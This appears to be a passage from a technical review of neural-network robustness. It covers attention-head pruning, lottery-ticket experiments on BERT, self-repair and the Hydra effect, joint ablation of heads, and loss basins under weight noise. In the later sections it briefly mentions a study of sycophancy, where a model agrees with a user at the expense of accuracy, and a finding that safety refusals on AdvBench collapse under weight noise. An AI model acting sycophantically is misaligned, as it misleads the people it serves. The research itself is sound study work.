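Voita and colleagues added the gates to a fully trained model and continued training it. By the end, almost every gate was either open or shut nearly all the time, so they could fix each one at 1 or 0 and test an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. In their main experiment, they froze the decoder to prevent it from compensating for lost encoder heads, while the rest of the encoder continued to train.

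### How few heads translation needs

On the WMT data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On the subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, removing all but 4 heads lowered it by 0.25. With only 4 heads left across six layers, at least two layers had no attention and passed the residual stream straight to their feed-forward blocks.

When Michel and colleagues kept a similar share of encoder heads but did not retrain, their translation model lost about 6 BLEU. They used a different language pair, more heads per layer and a different way of choosing heads, so retraining may not account for the whole gap, but it is the most obvious explanation for such a large one.

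Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model, including those in the decoder, and could remove 69 without lowering the score, which was 29.62 compared with 29.6 for the full model. With only 26 heads left, it was 28.90. Pruning removed encoder self-attention heads first, and the heads linking the two languages generally lasted longest, which fits the pattern Michel and colleagues found without retraining.

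Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models. The 26-head version scored 28.41, about half a point below the pruned model and 1.2 points below the full one. They suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with few of them. The pruned model's extra training may also have helped. A model that never had more than 26 heads can still translate nearly as well as one with 144, but this doesn't show what the other 118 heads were doing in the full model.

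Shim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Layer-Wise Pruning of Transformer Attention Heads for Efficient Language Modeling*, used similar gates on a small language model with 128 heads and found that performance declined more steadily. Perplexity rose from 23.24 to 23.45 with 17% of the heads removed, and to 24.85 with 44% removed. Their model has no separate feed-forward blocks. Each head contains a share of what those blocks normally hold, so removing a head takes away more than in a standard transformer.

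The result also depended on three training measures: raising λ gradually, starting with most gates open, and scaling up the output of the surviving heads to make up for the missing ones. Without these measures, perplexity at the strongest penalty ended 1.48 higher. This type of experiment therefore finds a sufficient number of heads, and a better training method might need fewer.

### What the surviving heads did

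Before pruning, Voita and colleagues looked at where each head's attention went and identified three roles. A positional head gives its largest attention weight to the neighbouring token on one particular side at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head links words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, and does so at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance for that relation.

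In the WMT model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the rule. The best head for finding a noun's adjective did not qualify, because it was right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the rule.

The third role, attention to rare words, belonged to a single head in the first layer. In the subtitle model, this head pointed to one of the two rarest tokens in 83% of sentences with at least one fairly uncommon token.

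Pruning the subtitle model's encoder to 17 heads left all of these roles in place. Heads with no recognised role tended to go earlier, and Voita and colleagues report that the positional and syntactic heads went last. However, they relabelled the heads in each pruned model and found that some roles had moved. For instance, positional heads had started to track grammatical relations. A role that lasts to the end evidently helps translation, but the head that originally performed it may still have been replaceable.

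To study the original heads, they used layer-wise relevance propagation before the pruning, tracing the score of the model's top-ranked word back through the network and dividing it among the heads. In each layer, a few heads received a much larger share than the others, and these were largely the ones with recognisable roles. The calculation doesn't remove anything, so it can't show how well the model would perform without those heads, but its results also can't be affected by anything the model learned later.

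### Retraining the "wrong" parts of BERT

According to the lottery-ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, a large untrained network contains smaller subnetworks that can match the full network's trained accuracy when trained alone for about as long. These "winning tickets" succeed because their random starting weights happen to suit the task.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested a version of this idea on the smaller BERT, starting from its pre-trained weights instead of random ones. They used nine language tasks, with five training runs each. To find a "good" subnetwork, they scored the heads with the gradient method of Michel and colleagues, extended the method to the 12 feed-forward blocks, and removed the lowest-scoring parts for as long as the model kept 90% of its full performance. A random subnetwork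 had the same size but randomly chosen parts. A "bad" subnetwork consisted of the pruned parts, plus random parts of the good subnetwork if there were too few pruned parts to match its size.

They tested each subnetwork as it stood, then reset its weights to their pre-trained values and trained it on the task again. Average accuracy on four of the tasks, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Task | Commonest answer | Full model | Good: before → after | Random: before → after | Bad: before → after |
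|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 35 | 84 | 76 → 80 | 64 → 79 | 60 → 80 |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 51 | 92 | 83 → 89 | 69 → 84 | 63 → 77 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 63 | 91 | 83 → 89 | 74 → 88 | 68 → 82 |
| Is a film review positive? | 51 | 93 | 84 → 87 | 69 → 89 | 62 → 86 |

Before retraining, the good subnetworks performed far better than the bad ones. This was guaranteed, because Prasanna and colleagues chose and tested them on the same examples. After retraining, the gap was much smaller, and on the first task the bad subnetworks performed as well as the good ones.

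Some of the bad subnetworks included parts of the good ones, though. On the first task, the good subnetwork kept about 55% of the weights on average and rejected 45%, so nearly a fifth of an equally large bad subnetwork had to come from the good one. On a grammar task, the share was nearly half. On the film reviews, the good subnetwork kept only 47%, so the bad one needed few or no weights from it and still scored within a point of it.

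A second experiment mostly avoids the overlap. Prasanna and colleagues kept only the parts that had survived in all five runs, typically 10 to 26% of the model, and compared them with equally small sets of either random parts or the parts least likely to survive. They report that both alternatives did nearly as well as the surviving parts on six of the nine tasks. On three of those six, however, even the surviving parts scored about the same as always giving the most common answer, so we can learn little from comparing the sets on those tasks.

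The choice of parts hardly mattered on three of the six informative tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, matching questions, and classifying film reviews. It mattered a great deal on the other three. The good set reached 83% at judging whether a passage answers a question, and the bad set 57%. The good set scored 0.49 on the grammar task and 0.80 on rating how similar two sentences are, while the bad set scored 0.13 on both. On these two scales, 0 means no relation to the right answers. The paper's title, "All Tickets Are Winning", therefore fits the first three tasks much better than the other three.

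The list of surviving heads also changed between runs that differed only in the random starting values of the final, task-specific layer. The five runs for each task agreed at only 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had low importance scores at any given point, so pruning one worked about as well as pruning another. The heads that always survived did not have more of the irregular attention patterns that might reflect grammar. Many of them attended to the previous or next token, much like the positional heads in the translation model.

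Prasanna and colleagues suspect the tasks may be easy enough for almost any large model to learn. After retraining, the bad subnetworks from the main experiment averaged 67 points over the nine tasks, about the same as an older, much simpler type of network that used ready-made word vectors (66). But similarly pruned copies of BERT that started from random weights averaged only 52, so even the rejected heads and feed-forward blocks contained something useful from pre-training.

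### Which conclusions each design allows

The success of bad subnetworks weakens one argument for specialised heads, that the heads left after pruning and retraining must be the ones the model relied on. If rejected parts can learn the task nearly as well, which heads survive may depend on small advantages or on chance. The trained model could still have had specialised heads. On the first task in the table, the bad subnetwork scored 60% before retraining and the good one 76%, so the trained model did depend more on some parts than on others. The bad subnetwork gained another 20 points during retraining, but that gain isn't evidence of how the work was divided before.

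Removing heads without retraining leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so the results describe the model as trained, though self-repair and altered inputs to later layers complicate them. If the model is retrained after the removal, a good score shows only that the remaining parts can learn the task. It can't show that the removed heads were redundant, because that would require the model to do as well without them before any retraining. A poor score after retraining is harder to interpret, because the task may need more heads, or the training may have been too short or used the wrong data.

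### Recovery in newer models

In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) removed 10 to 50% of the attention heads and feed-forward channels from two open Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They then trained the damaged models to match the word probabilities of a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. The average score recovered only slightly, rising by about one percentage point after training on general instructions and half a point after training on school mathematics. General instructions worked better even on the mathematics test, perhaps because the damaged models had partly lost the ability to give an answer in the expected form.

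This is far from the near-complete recovery of the translation model, but the training was very short. Salim and colleagues used 1.5 million tokens from each dataset, while Shim and colleagues, with a far smaller model, continued training for about 1.5 billion, counting repeats. Salim and colleagues also ran each training only once, on one family of models. Their result shows that brief training does little to repair the model, but not how well the remaining heads could do with more. The choice of data also matters. In *PASER* (2025), retraining a pruned LLaMA2-7B on a complete set of instruction data sometimes left it worse than no retraining.

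Models recovered much more in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), where Wagner, Roux and colleagues removed individual weights instead of heads. They deleted two of every four neighbouring weights, then adjusted the rest one layer at a time until each layer's output came close to the original's. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, deleting the smallest weights left an average accuracy of 41.2%, compared with 59.2% when the Wanda method chose the weights. After the adjustment, both versions scored 61.5%. At 72 billion parameters, the gap between the two methods shrank from 18 points to less than one, but in the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, a gap of nearly 4 points remained.

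In the larger models, the score after adaptation hardly depends on which of these two rules was used to select the weights. This agrees with the BERT results on the easier tasks, but it is weaker evidence about heads because deleting scattered weights leaves every head partly working.

Some recovery methods also teach the model new material. The method in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog* (2026) trains a pruned model on mathematics questions with worked solutions, then on harder problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A pruned model that does well in mathematics after such training may have gained part of that ability from the training.

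## How the rest of the network compensates for a missing head

When a head is removed, later heads and feed-forward blocks receive a residual stream that lacks its output. Their own outputs change in response, which can restore part of what the head contributed. This self-repair happens while the model is predicting the next token and, unlike retraining, leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers cannot detect it from a test score, so they have to measure what the later components add with and without the head.

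### Backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues came across this effect while tracing how the smallest GPT-2 completes the sentences about Mary and John. They found three "name mover" heads near the end of the network that copy "Mary" to the position where the model makes its prediction. When they removed these heads, other heads that had contributed little to the answer began to copy the name instead. They called these other heads "backup name movers".

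*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the backup heads also copy names in an undamaged model when it processes more varied text, although their label suggests that they do nothing until another head is removed. GPT-2 seems to have several heads that can copy names, and only some of them do so on the Mary and John sentences when the model is undamaged.

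Part of the recovery in GPT-2 also comes from copy suppression, in which some late heads lower the score of a word that earlier heads have already promoted. When the earlier heads are missing, there is less to suppress, so these late heads lower the score of "Mary" by less.

### Direct and total effect

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split the correct answer's logit into the amounts that each head and feed-forward block adds or subtracts. A head's direct effect is its share of that sum. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers remove the head and let every later component respond.

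Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit. If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the logit by 2.0. The experimenter removes it and the logit falls by only 0.5, so changes elsewhere must have restored 1.5. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as this difference:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5

The result can also be negative. A head in an early layer might add only 0.1 to the logit directly but supply information that several later heads use. If removing it lowers the logit by 3.0, the formula gives −2.9. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. Repair and breakage can occur together, and the formula gives only their net effect. A result of 1.5 could come from one later head adding 1.5 more, or from one adding 2.5 more while another adds 1.0 less because it lost its input.

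Two heads that can replace each other are harder to detect. For example, head A might normally add 2.0, while head B, in a later layer, would add almost the same amount, but only if A has not.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | removed | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| B | 2.0 | removed | 0 |
| A and B | removed | removed | −2.0 |

Removing A alone and B alone causes damage that adds up to only 0.1. Measuring direct effects identifies A but misses B, because B adds nothing in the intact model. Only removing both heads, or measuring B again after removing A, shows how much B can contribute.

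### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made such before-and-after measurements in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, an unreleased Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked first. They removed whole attention or feed-forward layers rather than single heads. They used resample ablation with outputs from 15 other prompts because the results varied a lot between prompts.

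McGrath and colleagues had expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. When they removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 raised the logit by much more than it had before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off, though they note that the model only partly replaces what was removed.

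Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was removed, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. If the removed layer had been adding 2.0 to the logit, the logit would fall by about 0.6. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. That 92% measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored.

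Layers near the start of the network had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as expected of layers whose output mainly feeds later layers. The last few layers had little after them that could compensate.

Much of the recovery came from late feed-forward layers rather than attention. In the intact model, these layers often lower the logit of the leading token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an attention layer stops promoting the token, the feed-forward layers lower its logit less. By layer 23, this weaker erasure made up almost the entire response.

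Erasure can produce the same numbers as a replacement head. Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to a logit and a later feed-forward layer responds by subtracting 1.5, for a net contribution of 0.5. Removing the attention layer also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.5. The formula again gives 1.5 of self-repair, even though no component has replaced the attention layer's contribution.

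McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference between erasure and self-repair in the narrower sense with a small model whose output is y = x + f. The part to be removed contributes x, which normally equals some input u, and a later part responds with f. Under complete erasure, f is always −x, so y is 0 with or without the first part. Under complete self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u and becomes u when x is set to 0, so y is always u. Removing the first part leaves y unchanged in both cases, but the model has a useful output only under self-repair.

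The study covers one model and one kind of task, and it follows a single token per prompt. Removing a whole attention layer is also a large intervention, since it disables all the layer's heads at once. The experiments cannot show which heads in the later layers respond.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time, using ordinary text instead of selected facts. Their main experiment covered every head in Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training data. For each token, they recorded the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded how much the logit changed.

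For many of the later heads, removing the head lowered the logit by less, on average, than the head had been adding, but the logit usually still fell. The same pattern appeared in other sizes of Pythia, in GPT-2 and in Llama-7B. So self-repair doesn't depend on a narrow task or on removing a whole layer, and it is seldom complete.

However, compensation varies widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted results for four heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens. For the same head, the rest of the network could compensate for almost none of the lost contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the size of the direct effect was almost no help in predicting the effect of removal. A rule such as "late heads recover 70% of their effect" would therefore fail for most individual predictions, even if it were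 right on average.

Pythia-1B showed some repair even when the missing head was in its last layer. Pythia's attention heads and feed-forward blocks run in parallel within each layer, so no other head or block comes after a last-layer head. Only the final normalisation follows, and Rushing and Nanda found that it alone can restore part of a lost logit.

#### The final normalisation

Before a model turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a scaling factor S that grows with the length of the vector. Most models use a procedure called LayerNorm or a close variant of it. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which makes all the remaining contributions larger. For a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia, the change in the logit is:

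change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a token's original logit is 15, the removed head was adding 1.0 to it, and the scaling factor shrinks enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−1.0) = −1.02. The logit falls by 0.72 instead of 1.0, so a 2% change in scale restores 28% of the head's contribution.

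Rushing and Nanda measured the scaling factor for one head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The factor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been adding to it. The measured amount of self-repair therefore depends partly on the value that replaces the head's output.

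Across several models, the normalisation restored an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda measured this on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw values were too extreme to average. They describe the average as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

This mechanism also helps less than the word "repair" implies. Dividing by a smaller number stretches all the gaps between logits by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. This makes the model more confident in the correct token if that token still ranks first after the head's removal, but leaves the token further behind if the removal has already dropped it to second place.

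#### Anti-erasure neurons

The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda studied is a more detailed version of the erasure in Chinchilla. Each of the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward block adds its own small vector to the residual stream. Some neurons in the last block lower the logit of the correct token while the model is intact, and lower it less once an earlier head is missing. Rushing and Nanda call this change anti-erasure.

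A few neurons can account for much of the compensation for a missing head. In Llama-7B, where each block has 11,008 neurons, researchers removed one late head and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On more than 40% of those tokens, a single neuron restored at least a tenth of the head's contribution. But the neurons responsible varied with the text. Among the tokens where the last block of Pythia-160M compensated most, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16%.

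Rushing and Nanda don't give the overall share of self-repair due to anti-erasure neurons, because they decided that small changes to the experiment could alter it too much. About 40% of the neurons in the last block also shifted slightly when a head was missing, some raising the logit and others lowering it, so the strongest few can appear to restore more than the block does as a whole. It is therefore unknown how much self-repair the two mechanisms leave unexplained, since there is no total for the neurons and only a rough figure for the normalisation.

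### Removing several heads together

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang (2026) tested removing induction heads together. These heads let a model continue a repeated passage. If the text contains "blue lamp" and later "blue" again, an induction head finds the earlier "blue" and raises the score of "lamp".

Wang gave each model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can't predict the random tokens in the first block, but it can predict the second block by copying from the first. The in-context gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In the smallest GPT-2, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21, a gain of 12.40.

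He picked the five heads in each model that most clearly showed the induction pattern. He also looked for a wider group that might work with them, using only the model's weights. For each pair of heads, he calculated a coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes to the residual stream, R is a matrix through which the later head reads from it, and the double bars denote the size of a matrix. C is 0 if the later head cannot read anything the earlier one writes, and rises towards 1 as their main directions line up. A clustering procedure then sorted the strongly coupled heads into groups. In the smallest GPT-2, one group of 30 contained all five induction heads.

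Wang removed heads by mean ablation and measured the share of the gain that disappeared:

| Model | Heads in group | Five induction heads removed | Rest of group removed | Whole group removed | Random heads removed, same number as group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
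| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |

Values above 100% mean the copied block became harder to predict than the original. In GPT-2 large and the two Pythia models, one or two of the five induction heads fell outside the group.

Removing the five clearest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The highest figure, from GPT-Neo, is doubtful because that model also lost 63.5% when Wang removed 32 random heads. Almost any damage seems to disrupt its copying. The next highest figure is 60.8%, in GPT-2 small.

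The low figures for the two larger GPT-2 models overstate how fully these models compensated. In GPT-2 medium, the loss on the copied block rose from 0.20 to 0.62, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 82% to 54%. This rise in loss is less than 5% of the gain because a model that cannot copy at all has a loss above 12. Five heads are also a smaller fraction of a larger model, so these figures don't contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models recovered less when equally important heads were removed.

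Wang did not measure how the other heads' outputs changed. Some may have contributed more after the ablation, as in self-repair, while others may have been copying all along. The scores are consistent with any mixture of the two.

#### More or less than the sum

Removing heads together can do more or less damage than the sum of removing them separately. In GPT-2 small, the separate losses from removing the five induction heads and the other 25 heads in the group add up to 133.7% of the gain, but removing all 30 together destroyed 94.7%. A loss near 134% was hardly possible, because little of the gain remains once the model stops copying. Induction heads also rely on earlier heads that record, at each position, which token came before. Removing either the induction heads or these earlier heads stops the copying, so removing both does little further damage.

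Among the other 25 heads, the joint effect was much larger than the sum of the separate effects. Removing the head that most clearly records the previous token reduced the gain by 1.9%, and removing the remaining 24 reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9%. This resembles the example of heads A and B and suggests that some of the 24 can compensate for the loss of the previous-token head.

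Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found the same mixture in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-it. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, and tested heads that seemed to matter for three versions of it. They measured damage by KL divergence, which is 0 if the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. They then divided the damage from removing several heads together by the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The ratio was between 0.17 and 0.24 for six heads, depending on the version of sycophancy, and between 0.96 and 1.48 for ten heads. Among six pairs of heads, three had ratios between 1.4 and 1.7 and the other three were below 0.3.

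Heads that can substitute for one another should produce a high ratio. In the table for A and B, the separate effects add up to 0.1 and the joint effect is 2.0, a ratio of 20. Jain and colleagues interpret the low ratios as this kind of redundancy, but a ratio below 0.5 for a pair means that removing both heads did less damage than removing the more important one alone. The most likely cause is that the two heads push the predictions in opposite directions, so removing the second cancels some of the damage from removing the first.

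The high ratios don't necessarily show cooperation either. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Removing two heads that have identical effects on the logits and never interact would therefore cause four times as much divergence as removing either alone, which gives a ratio of 2. The effects in Gemma were small, so this could account for the pairs above 1. Measuring the changes in the logits directly would avoid the problem.

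### Possible causes

Kevin Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 compensates because it was trained with dropout. Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero at each training step, so the model learns to predict without relying on any one of them. But compensation doesn't require dropout, because Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla without it and Chinchilla still compensates. Dropout may still strengthen the effect in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training has a similar result because it sometimes breaks components by accident, but they have not tested this.

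A simpler reason why models survive damage is that the residual stream is additive, so deleting a layer leaves the earlier layers' output in place. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how well models tolerate such deletions by removing whole layers, one at a time, from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In a separate test, they swapped neighbouring layers, for instance running layer 11 before layer 10. They did not retrain the models.

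When any single layer other than the first was removed, the model's top choice still matched that of the intact model for 72 to 95% of tokens, whether or not the choice was correct. Removing the first layer was catastrophic. Models with more layers held up better, partly because each layer is a smaller share of the model, a twelfth of the smallest GPT-2 but a forty-eighth of the largest. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, and Lad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because of dropout and the smaller number of parameters in each GPT-2 layer.

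Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The swap should have been very disruptive if each layer depended closely on the result of the one before. Lad and colleagues propose that the residual stream lets training build many short, partly independent routes through the network. On this account, the routes' contributions add up like votes, so losing one route seldom changes the outcome.

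Self-repair can't be explained if each component contributes independently. If a head that adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit were removed and every other component added the same amount as before, the logit would fall by 2.0, apart from the effect of normalisation. The model might still choose the correct token because of the many remaining contributions, but nothing would compensate for the missing head. In Chinchilla, later layers did change their contributions after a deletion. The additive residual stream can explain why a model survives a deletion, but it doesn't explain this compensation, known as the Hydra effect.

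The iterative inference hypothesis predicts this kind of compensation. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream carries a running estimate of the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Rushing and Nanda describe how this could produce backup heads. An early component writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to respond copies the name and adds a signal that this is done, so later heads with the same ability stay inactive. If the first head is missing, the original signal remains in the stream, and a later head copies the name instead.

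Rushing and Nanda found some support for this in GPT-2 small. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream from the point where the name movers read it, the backup heads began copying names. In GPT-2 medium, they added multiples of one head's output back into that head's own input. The larger the multiple, the more the head's direct effect shrank, as one would expect if the output contains a signal that the job is done. But other heads increased their effect when they received their own output.

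There is also evidence against iterative inference as a general account. Rushing and Nanda remark, without giving figures, that the network does not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads. Richard Wang removed heads jointly and showed that GPT-2 small has substitutes for its main previous-token head, but these may have been active before the removal. Some circuits also need several different heads to act in sequence, and a later layer cannot easily repeat the whole sequence.

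The accuracy figures from the layer swaps are consistent with iterative inference, since two small corrections to a guess could often be made in either order, but they are equally consistent with independent votes. Lad and colleagues also applied the final matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. Through roughly the first half of the network, these predictions came hardly any closer to the final one, which counts against the idea that every layer improves a guess at the next token.

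If layers refine a running guess, they seem to do so mainly in the second half of the network. This fits the Chinchilla results, where compensation was strongest in the middle and later layers, but the agreement may come from the method. The experiments on Chinchilla and Pythia measured only the repair of direct effects, and heads in early layers have almost no direct effect. If a later head replaced information that an early head normally supplies to other heads, neither experiment would have counted it as repair.

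## Adding random noise to the weights

Researchers add random noise to a model's weights to test how precise the weights need to be, whereas they use pruning to test which parts the model needs. Engineers care about precision because some low-power chips store weights imprecisely. Other researchers have used noise to imitate aphasia. If the noise is weak enough, a short formula predicts how much it harms the model.

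### Why small noise measures flatness

Let θ stand for all the model's weights, L(θ) for its loss, and ε for the noise. When the noise is small, the new loss is approximately

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + g · ε + ½ εᵀHε

Here g is the list of slopes, one per weight. The Hessian H is a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Each entry on its diagonal is the curvature h for one weight, which Le Cun and colleagues used to choose which weights to delete. The entries off the diagonal measure how much changing one weight alters the slope for another.

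Now average over many draws of additive noise. Each weight is as likely to rise as to fall, so the slope term g · ε averages to zero. The draws for different weights are independent, so the terms that involve two different weights also average to zero. Only the diagonal is left, and the square of each error averages σ². This gives

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ σ² (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …) = ½ σ² Tr(H)

where Tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal. For two weights with curvatures of 4 and 0.01 and a σ of 0.1, the expected rise is ½ × 0.01 × 4.01, or about 0.02, and nearly all of it comes from the first weight. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) credits the argument to a 1995 paper by Bishop about noise on a network's inputs, although its own version of the formula leaves out the factor of ½.

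To picture the trace, we can treat the loss as the height of a landscape and the weights as a position in it. Training ends near the floor of a valley. If the floor is wide and flat, the curvatures are small, and a random step hardly changes the height. If the valley is narrow, the same step raises the height sharply. *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) uses the trace as its measure of flatness for this reason. But the trace is only the sum of the curvatures, so it doesn't show whether a few directions are very steep while billions are flat. Random noise barely moves the weights along the steep directions, but a deliberately chosen change can move them that way.

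The formula also covers noise whose strength differs between weights. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) gives the general form as ½ Tr(HΣ), where the matrix Σ contains the variances and covariances of the errors. Multiplicative noise gives a weight w an error with standard deviation σ|w|, so the expected rise in loss becomes σ² times the sum of ½hw² over all weights. Optimal Brain Damage calls ½hw² the weight's saliency and uses it to estimate how much deleting that weight would raise the loss. Multiplicative noise with a σ of 0.1 should therefore raise the loss by about 1% of what the formula predicts for deleting every weight.

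Losses published by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, make it possible to check the formula on a small language model. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 127 million parameters to a loss of 3.05 and then added noise of increasing strength. The rise of 0.08 at σ = 0.01 implies a trace of about 1,600, which gives these predictions for the other noise levels:

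| σ | Measured rise in loss | Rise predicted by ½σ²Tr(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 (used to find the trace) |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.72 |
| 0.035 | 4.36 | 0.98 |

At σ = 0.02 the loss rises twice as much as predicted, and at 0.03 about four times as much. The formula includes only the slope and the curvature, and with stronger noise the terms it leaves out dominate. Measuring flatness at the trained weights therefore doesn't predict the noise level at which a model will collapse.

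The formula also applies only to a loss that changes smoothly. Accuracy changes in jumps, one question at a time, and has no useful curvature, so researchers have to measure directly how benchmark scores respond to noise.

### Basins in benchmark scores

Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all trained to follow instructions. For each model, they picked a random direction, moved the weights along it in small steps, and ran the same four tests after each step. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions about many subjects), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), HumanEval (programming tasks) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a safe model should refuse).

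The scores stayed level near the trained weights and collapsed further out. Chen and colleagues call the level region a basin. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 100% up to a σ of 0.001, while mathematics stayed at 84% and MMLU at 76% up to 0.0015. They describe the scores inside the basin as "literally unchanged", but the programming score had a less tidy curve:

| σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
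|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 11% | 0% |

As noise increased, the model's score stayed nearly flat at first, then declined gradually, then fell very steeply. It had already lost 8 points by σ = 0.003, half the noise level at which it reached zero.

In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the MMLU basin, and the programming basin was narrower. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the MMLU basin. Chen and colleagues suggest that pre-training creates a broad basin for basic abilities and that later training creates narrower ones for mathematics, programming and safety. However, they found that easier tests tend to have wider basins, so a narrow basin may be partly due to a hard test rather than to the model learning the ability late.

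Larger models had wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) had no clear plateau, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. This comparison uses the same σ for every model without adjusting for the magnitude of each model's weights, so the larger models may not have suffered the same relative damage.

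Each of these curves follows a single random direction, and another direction could look different. To check, Chen and colleagues tested many random directions on Qwen2.5-7B and concluded, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of directions left its safety score unchanged, so random directions do seem to have similar effects. The width of the safety basin is less certain, because the paper gives the noise strength in its tests as 0.003 in one place and as 0.01 or 0.03 in others.

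### A plateau or a slope

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, had already found a basin for safety, but reported that other abilities were best at the trained weights and declined gradually as noise increased. If so, there would be no region in which random changes to a model's weights do no harm.

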